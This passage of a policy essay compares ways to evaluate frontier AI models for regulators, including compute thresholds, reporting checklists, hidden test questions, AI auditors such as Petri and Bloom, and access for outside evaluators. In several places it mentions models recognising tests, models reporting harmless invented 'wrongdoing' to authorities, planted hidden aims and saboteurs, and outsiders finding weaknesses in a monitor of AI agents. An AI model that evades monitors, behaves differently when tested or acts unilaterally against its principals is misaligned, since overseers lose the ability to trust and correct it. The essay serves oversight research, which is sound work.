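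Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought, and that a pause by one company would achieve little if rivals carried on. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think that the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a threshold with severe consequences gives the people who interpret the tests a reason to be lenient, and they have more room for leniency once the tests are saturated.

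In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they think the old pause commitment was less binding than it looked. An escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors didn't have similar ones. Williams and Freund were worried when Anthropic dropped the commitment, but they came to see the rewritten policy more favourably because they prefer openness about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

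Saturated tests don't fully explain the rewrite. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty over its lower weapons threshold but applied the stricter protections anyway, and it considers the burden reasonable. For the higher thresholds, it believed the protections might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It attributes the rewrite to the combination of this difficulty, political resistance to regulation and ambiguous evidence. The burden of acting seems to have determined how Anthropic resolved the ambiguity, and better tests would have removed only part of the problem.

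In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz made a narrower objection that is harder to answer. He argued that if a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, the company should either presume the model has the ability or find better tests. Anthropic came close to the first option when it wrote the sabotage report. It could reply that it only meant its tests to rule the ability out, but then it needed another way to establish that a model has the ability, and it used a survey for that.

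### Counting computing operations

The number of computing operations used to train a model is easier for regulators to read than any test score. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to choose questions, prompts or experts. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked.

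Compute thresholds go out of date in two opposite ways. As training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. The chairs of the EU's Code were worried about this caseload. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a model whose ability would once have put it above the threshold can now fall below it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

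The useful-life formula also applies here, with the halving time in place of the doubling time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is twice the EU's threshold, so about eight months later a developer should have been able to match GPT-4 while staying just below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 21 months after GPT-4. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a sixth of GPT-4's total. An eight-month halving time predicts almost exactly that sixfold reduction. V3 also outperformed the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks, so efficiency probably improved by more than this.

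Newer models can also improve their answers by reasoning for longer after a user asks a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker emphasised that the link between computing and risk is unstable. She expected fixed thresholds to fail, and preferred thresholds that change as the field does and include other measures of risk.

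Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter because it is easy to measure, available early and hard to reduce without making the model less capable. They would use it to choose which models deserve a closer look, and base decisions about protections on evaluations of what those models can do. If the threshold is used only as a filter, an outdated number mostly means that officials examine some models unnecessarily and miss others. Treating the same number as proof that models below it are safe would be a much more serious mistake, and it would get worse as training became more efficient.

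EU lawmakers partly planned for their threshold going out of date. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend that the legislature change them.

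## Designs that try to be both checkable and searching

A regulator can use training compute to decide which models need closer examination, but people still have to examine them. Ideally, the examiners could follow up surprises and an official could check their work afterwards. Researchers, companies and the drafters of the EU's Code have tried or proposed at least five ways to achieve both. Nobody seems to have compared them on the same models, so judging them depends largely on reasoning about how each one works.

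### A standard report for any test

The easiest approach is to standardise what evaluators disclose and let them choose the test. STREAM, a reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, revised with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A grader reads a company's report and gives each criterion one point, half a point or none.

To get full marks on one criterion, the company has to state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the sample answer, an imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it can. If the model scored 65%, the company couldn't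 claim that its threshold had always been 70%.

Other criteria cover the number of runs, the average or best result, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. A company that ran a test 20 times and published the best score would have to disclose the other 19 runs or make a false written statement. If a detail could help somebody build a weapon, the company can leave it out of the public report, but it must show the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body must confirm this in a statement.

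All this takes little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they tried not to ask for much beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. But people can't report a fault they haven't noticed. A full STREAM report on Singapore's first run of the school mathematics test would still have given a score of 89.9%, because nobody yet knew that the software was misreading answers. The one sample question and answer that STREAM requires would have had about a 6% chance of showing the fault.

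STREAM's first version is also for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or human uplift studies. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers every stage from design to documentation, with specific advice for benchmarks and uplift studies and more general advice for other methods. So reporting standards are arriving first for the tests that were already easiest to report. An equivalent for expert red-teaming might record who the experts were, how many hours they had, which version of the model they used, which ideas they tried and abandoned, and how they confirmed their findings, so that an official could at least guess how likely the team was to find a fault.

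Even a well-described test can support a bad conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, therefore propose that developers publish the assumptions that connect their tests to a claim of safety. For an existing model there are three:

- the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task
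- the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities

Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they were inadequate.

The middle assumption is easy to get wrong. Most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test need images. A model that couldn't read images would do badly on the full test but might still give a would-be attacker excellent written advice, so its low score would be poor evidence of safety. If a company had to write the assumption down, the company or a reviewer would probably notice this.

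Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that the gap between a warning sign and the danger is long enough for a test to fall inside it. They describe the gap in terms of training compute, but the same problem arises with time. Suppose the warning sign is success at eight-hour tasks and the danger begins at 16 hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months and a company tests every six, its models could pass both points between two rounds of tests.

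The main difficulty with the proposal is how much development it would stop. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the three assumptions for existing models when the danger is misuse by people. When the danger is a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to show that evaluators have drawn out everything it can do. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt development of the most capable models now. People who consider such models an imminent danger would be content with that, but others would probably reject the rule or appoint reviewers who accept weak justifications.

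A milder version would keep the declaration and drop the automatic halt. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already requires something similar. Under Measure 7.2, a company must explain in detail why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can later check those conditions against what happened, without relying on any particular test.

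### Questions that developers haven't seen

Keeping test questions secret can prevent companies from training on them. Disclosing such training in a report doesn't undo its effect on the score. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that uses secret data, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, organisations submit original data that the public can't get, together with a meaningful task that uses it. Developers submit their models, which run in an isolated environment on the same data, with the same metrics and scoring. NIST planned the first evaluations for August 2026, on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

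Outside evaluators often have to send their questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. The EU's Code has companies promise not to train on the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission, but an official would find it hard to verify that they kept the promise. If evaluators run the model on their own systems, the developer never sees the questions, but a company may be reluctant to hand over a model worth billions of dollars.

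Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI's mathematicians wrote some of the most carefully prepared questions in the field, yet 42% contained errors. Someone therefore has to check NIST's questions without publishing them. If 42% of the questions are faulty and a reviewer can recognise the faults, a random sample of five would reveal at least one 93% of the time (1 − 0.58⁵). If 16% are faulty, as in the set of software problems that OpenAI audited, the reviewer would need 18 questions for a 95% chance. Such a review would be affordable even if each question took several specialists a day, but the reviewer would have to be independent of NIST and keep the questions secret.

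NIST could also publish old questions once it had replaced them. If a test had 400 questions and NIST replaced 100 after every round, each question would become public after four rounds. Outsiders could then find past mistakes, and two successive rounds would still share 300 questions for comparing models. But NIST would need 100 new questions for every round, which becomes a serious burden when the questions have to be hard enough for the best models.

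Hidden questions protect well against memorising, weakly against repeated attempts, and not at all against a model that can tell whenever it is being tested. They also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. AITE's first subjects have little to do with weapons or loss of control, so its first results will be better evidence of whether the method works than of whether a model is dangerous.

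### Investigators that are themselves AI models

An AI investigator, unlike a human expert, can repeat an open-ended search from scratch. Anthropic released two open-source tools for this, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025.

A Petri run starts with a short plain-language instruction, such as to find out whether a model would help a company hide a safety problem. One AI model, the auditor, plans a scenario, writes the users' messages, invents software tools and makes up the results when the model under test tries to use them. If an approach turns up nothing, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the whole conversation for traits such as deception, and a person reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

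Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing at an invented company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. The conversations suggested that the models were partly responding to how much the scenario resembled a story about corporate crime. Someone who only counted the reports to the authorities might have taken them as evidence of a strong conscience.

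Bloom starts from a behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. It works out what the behaviour would look like, generates many situations that might produce it, runs them and judges the results. The situations differ each time, so a developer can't simply memorise them. Another team can use the same settings to generate new conversations and check whether the behaviour occurs at a similar rate. This is a looser kind of reproducibility than repeating fixed questions, but it may be more useful to an official who cares about the behaviour rather than 100 particular prompts.

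To validate Bloom, Anthropic gave models ten odd behaviours and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from an ordinary one. It could for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, people read the conversations and found that the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often. Anthropic also had people score 40 conversations and compared their scores with those of several candidate judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores (1 would mean exactly the same order).

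That is good evidence that the judge can rank conversations roughly correctly, but it isn't enough to justify a pass mark. Suppose a judge gives every conversation two points more than a person would, on a scale of 1 to 10. The correlation would hardly change, but if a score of 7 or more counted as misbehaviour, every conversation that people had rated 5 or 6 would count as well. A regulator would need to check that the judge agrees with people near the pass mark, separately for each company's models, since judges can make different mistakes with different models. Anthropic's judge is also an Anthropic model, but because the tools are open, a rival could run the same test with another judge and see whether the ranking of companies changed.

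Running the tool more times would help much less than the usual formula for independent runs suggests, so many runs aren't equivalent to many experts. Combining many runs of the agent that looked for Anthropic's planted aim raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, but four independent runs would have produced at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the runs tended to miss the same things, or the step that combined them discarded some correct answers.

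People still have to read what the tools produce, as the exercise with hidden saboteurs showed. The human auditor had less than four seconds for each conversation, so he couldn't have found all the saboteurs without using the scores to decide where to look. An official who wanted to save money would probably cut the reading, because the scores look complete without it.

The tools also depend on models that will be replaced. A stronger auditor may find misbehaviour that the old one missed, so a rise in reported misbehaviour from one year to the next could come from a change in either the tested model or the auditor. Keeping the old auditor makes results comparable for longer but leaves the search weaker than it could be.

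### Reserving hours for open-ended work

If managers neglect exploration because nobody rewards it, a regulator could require a minimum amount. The drafters of the EU's Code tried this. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, included a large number of "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs), which were numerical targets for measuring whether a company was keeping its commitments. Three of them concerned staff time:

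| Work | Target | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation for the highest tiers of risk | 75% | Engineering hours on the company's largest non-safety project |
| Elicitation for lower tiers | 33% | Engineering hours on the company's largest non-safety project |
| Exploratory safety research | 10% of staff hours | All research hours |

The two targets for engineering hours were therefore for elicitation. Only the 10% target was for exploration, and it was set at zero for small companies and companies that release only open-source models.

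Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a big company with reasonable safety practices could comply with almost all the rules for the most capable models by hiring up to three more people. His main exception was the elicitation targets, which were tied to the company's largest non-safety project. He pointed out that this project might be the company's next flagship model, with dozens or hundreds of people on it, so the company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. He also thought it harmful to separate safety from other work so sharply, and wanted the drafters to scrap the targets.

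But the targets may have required much less. The accompanying text asked companies, for the most severe risks, to roughly match the "elicitation efforts" on their leading non-safety research projects. Suppose the largest project has 200 engineers, ten of whom work on getting the best performance out of the model. On Brundage's reading, the 75% target requires the equivalent of 150 engineers. If the 75% applies only to elicitation work, seven or eight would be enough. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree by a factor of twenty about what the target requires.

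*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, raised another objection, that fixed percentages of engineering hours could lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage new techniques and automation, including for red-teaming. It doesn't specify which targets it means, but its wording fits the ones for elicitation. The submission came from a party with an interest in lighter rules, but the argument is sound. If a company built a tool that did in ten hours what had taken its engineers 1,000, its testing might improve while its recorded effort fell sharply.

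The exploration target is easier to defend, since there may be no better way to protect work whose results nobody can predict. In the earlier example of a team with 100 days, a 10% minimum would raise open-ended work from six days to ten and recover about a quarter of the lost value. The actual target would have gone much further because it applied to all research, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have needed the equivalent of 100 doing exploratory safety research. The company could also have moved towards the target by relabelling existing work, and an official would have had trouble telling relabelled work from new work. Brundage objected to the zero target for open-source developers because he saw no clear safety reason for it.

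Other targets in the draft could have discouraged exploration. One was that half the evaluations a company used as evidence for the highest tier of risk should be reproduced. A company with ten such evaluations, four of them reproduced, could have met the target by paying for one more reproduction or by leaving two of the unreproduced ones out of its report. The evaluations left out would probably have included the open-ended ones. The draft did let companies relax the usual standards of rigour for exploratory research if they documented it. The final Code is less clear on this, and seems to hold open-ended testing to the same reproducibility requirement as everything else.

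The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped all the KPIs in March 2025. It says the drafters "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and that nobody should expect KPIs in the final version. The introduction gives no reason, so it's unclear how much any one objection mattered. The third draft also says measures should avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", because companies might find ways around them. But the second draft had the same principle alongside the targets for hours, which are a proxy for how hard a company has looked.

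The final Code kept the duty to do open-ended testing but removed the number. Companies must describe the access and other resources they gave to their own evaluation teams and to independent evaluators. Besides the five random samples from each evaluation, they must hand over any run that materially affected their understanding of a risk. This suits open-ended work much better than random sampling does. An official can therefore see that a company spent only three days exploring a model and ask why. But the Code sets no fixed minimum, so a company could do very little open-ended testing and the AI Office might not object.

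### A screen first, then experts

A regulator with too few experts could run standard tests on every model and have experts examine only those that the tests can't clear. The second draft suggested a similar approach for companies, which could begin with literature reviews or public benchmarks and move on to more thorough work where the risk seemed to justify it.

How well this works depends on where the regulator sets the screen's threshold. Suppose five of 20 models are dangerous, and an expert campaign recognises a dangerous model 90% of the time. At one threshold, the screen flags 80% of the dangerous models (four of five) and 20% of the harmless ones (three of 15). At a more cautious threshold, it flags 95% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones.

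| Models that experts examine | Expert campaigns | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 4.5 |
| Those flagged at the ordinary mark | 7 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus a random quarter of the rest | About 10 | 3.8 |
| Those flagged at the cautious mark | About 12 | 4.3 |

The cautious mark finds almost as many dangerous models as examining everything, with about eight fewer campaigns. Random checks find few extra models in this example, but they show the regulator how often the screen misses something. They also mean a company can't be sure that a low score will keep the experts away.

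These percentages are invented, and a real screen's usefulness changes over time. Anthropic's threshold on its virology test now flags all of the company's recent models, so using it as a screen would save experts no time. A screen that companies have learned to pass is worse, because experts then examine the wrong models.

What the experts can find then depends on what the company lets them do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

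| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send messages and read replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning or its safeguards off | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | They can also train it further on their own data and see some of its internal activity | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large jump in ability |
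| AL3 | They can inspect and alter its internal activity in full | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls best practice, that AL2 corresponds to the state of the art, and that AL3 goes beyond both. If a regulator and a company both used these labels, an official could at least check whether evaluators had received the promised level of access.

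Deeper access should make a clean result more reassuring, as Anthropic's exercise with a planted aim suggested, but it can also expose a company's secrets. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts or having them work on site, but these measures take staff time.

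Time is often the scarcest of the three. The Code's guideline is at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they fall back on existing tools and public benchmarks. A tight release schedule can therefore push evaluators towards standard tests even when no regulator requires them. But if evaluators have access for longer, the company may keep changing the model, and they may end up testing a version that it never releases.

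Brundage suggested going further by putting outside assessors inside companies as "employees for a week" every few months. They would report to the EU on whether the company was complying, which would spare the company's staff some paperwork. He also suggested that the AI Office reward companies for deeper access by asking them for less documentation. A week every three months would come to 20 working days a year, the same as the Code's guideline for a single evaluation. That might be enough for an experienced assessor to see whether a company follows its own rules, but it leaves little time to search a model for something nobody expected.

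Brundage now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. Its founding framework, with 47 co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) links this to an Illinois law signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Like the audits in California's vetoed bill, these audits don't have to involve probing the model.

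For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR said the process had no established template and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. The lack of a template makes it harder for officials to compare companies, but it probably helps evaluators who don't yet know what to look for.

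In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. The closest thing to an embedded evaluation since then is an exercise METR announced in October. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. METR's announcement doesn't link the work to Altman's pledge. The exercise is good evidence that two outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed, but it doesn't show that either company has set up the lasting arrangement its chief executive seemed to promise.

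Embedded evaluators could also become too friendly with the company, or depend on it for their next invitation. Some of the Code's rules would help. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. METR had weaker protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Under the lobbying submission's proposal, the Code would instead accept less intrusive outside checks, such as rewards for people who report faults.

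### Comparing and combining the designs

The ratings below are judgements, because few of these designs have had a fair trial.

| Design | Reproducibility | Finding the unforeseen | Resistance to gaming | Speed of renewal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard report | Helps others repeat a test | None of its own | Exposes selective reporting if the company is honest | Rarely needs it | Low |
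| Hidden questions | High for whoever holds them | Low | Good against memorising, poor against test recognition | As fast as people can write new questions | Moderate, every round |
| AI investigators | Rates can be similar, conversations differ | Moderate | Fresh situations help, but models may recognise them | Days | Low to run, more to read |
| Reserved hours | Anyone can count hours, but not repeat the search | High if staff use them well | Poor, since companies can relabel work | The work can change at once | High |
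| Screen, then experts | High for the screen, low for the search | High for models that reach experts | Limited by the screen, better with random checks | Fast for experts, slower for the screen | High per model, but for fewer models |

A regulator can combine several of these designs, and METR and Redwood's exercise suggests how. The two testers needed access and time, and nobody could have written their attacks down in advance. But once they had found a weakness, an evaluator could turn it into a fixed test of whether OpenAI had repaired it. An AI investigator could generate hundreds of variations to see whether the repair covered more than the original attack, and a second body could keep some of those variations hidden for the next round. Officials would then have a repeatable test of a real weakness within weeks, but they would still need to pay for another three weeks of open-ended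 work to find the next one.
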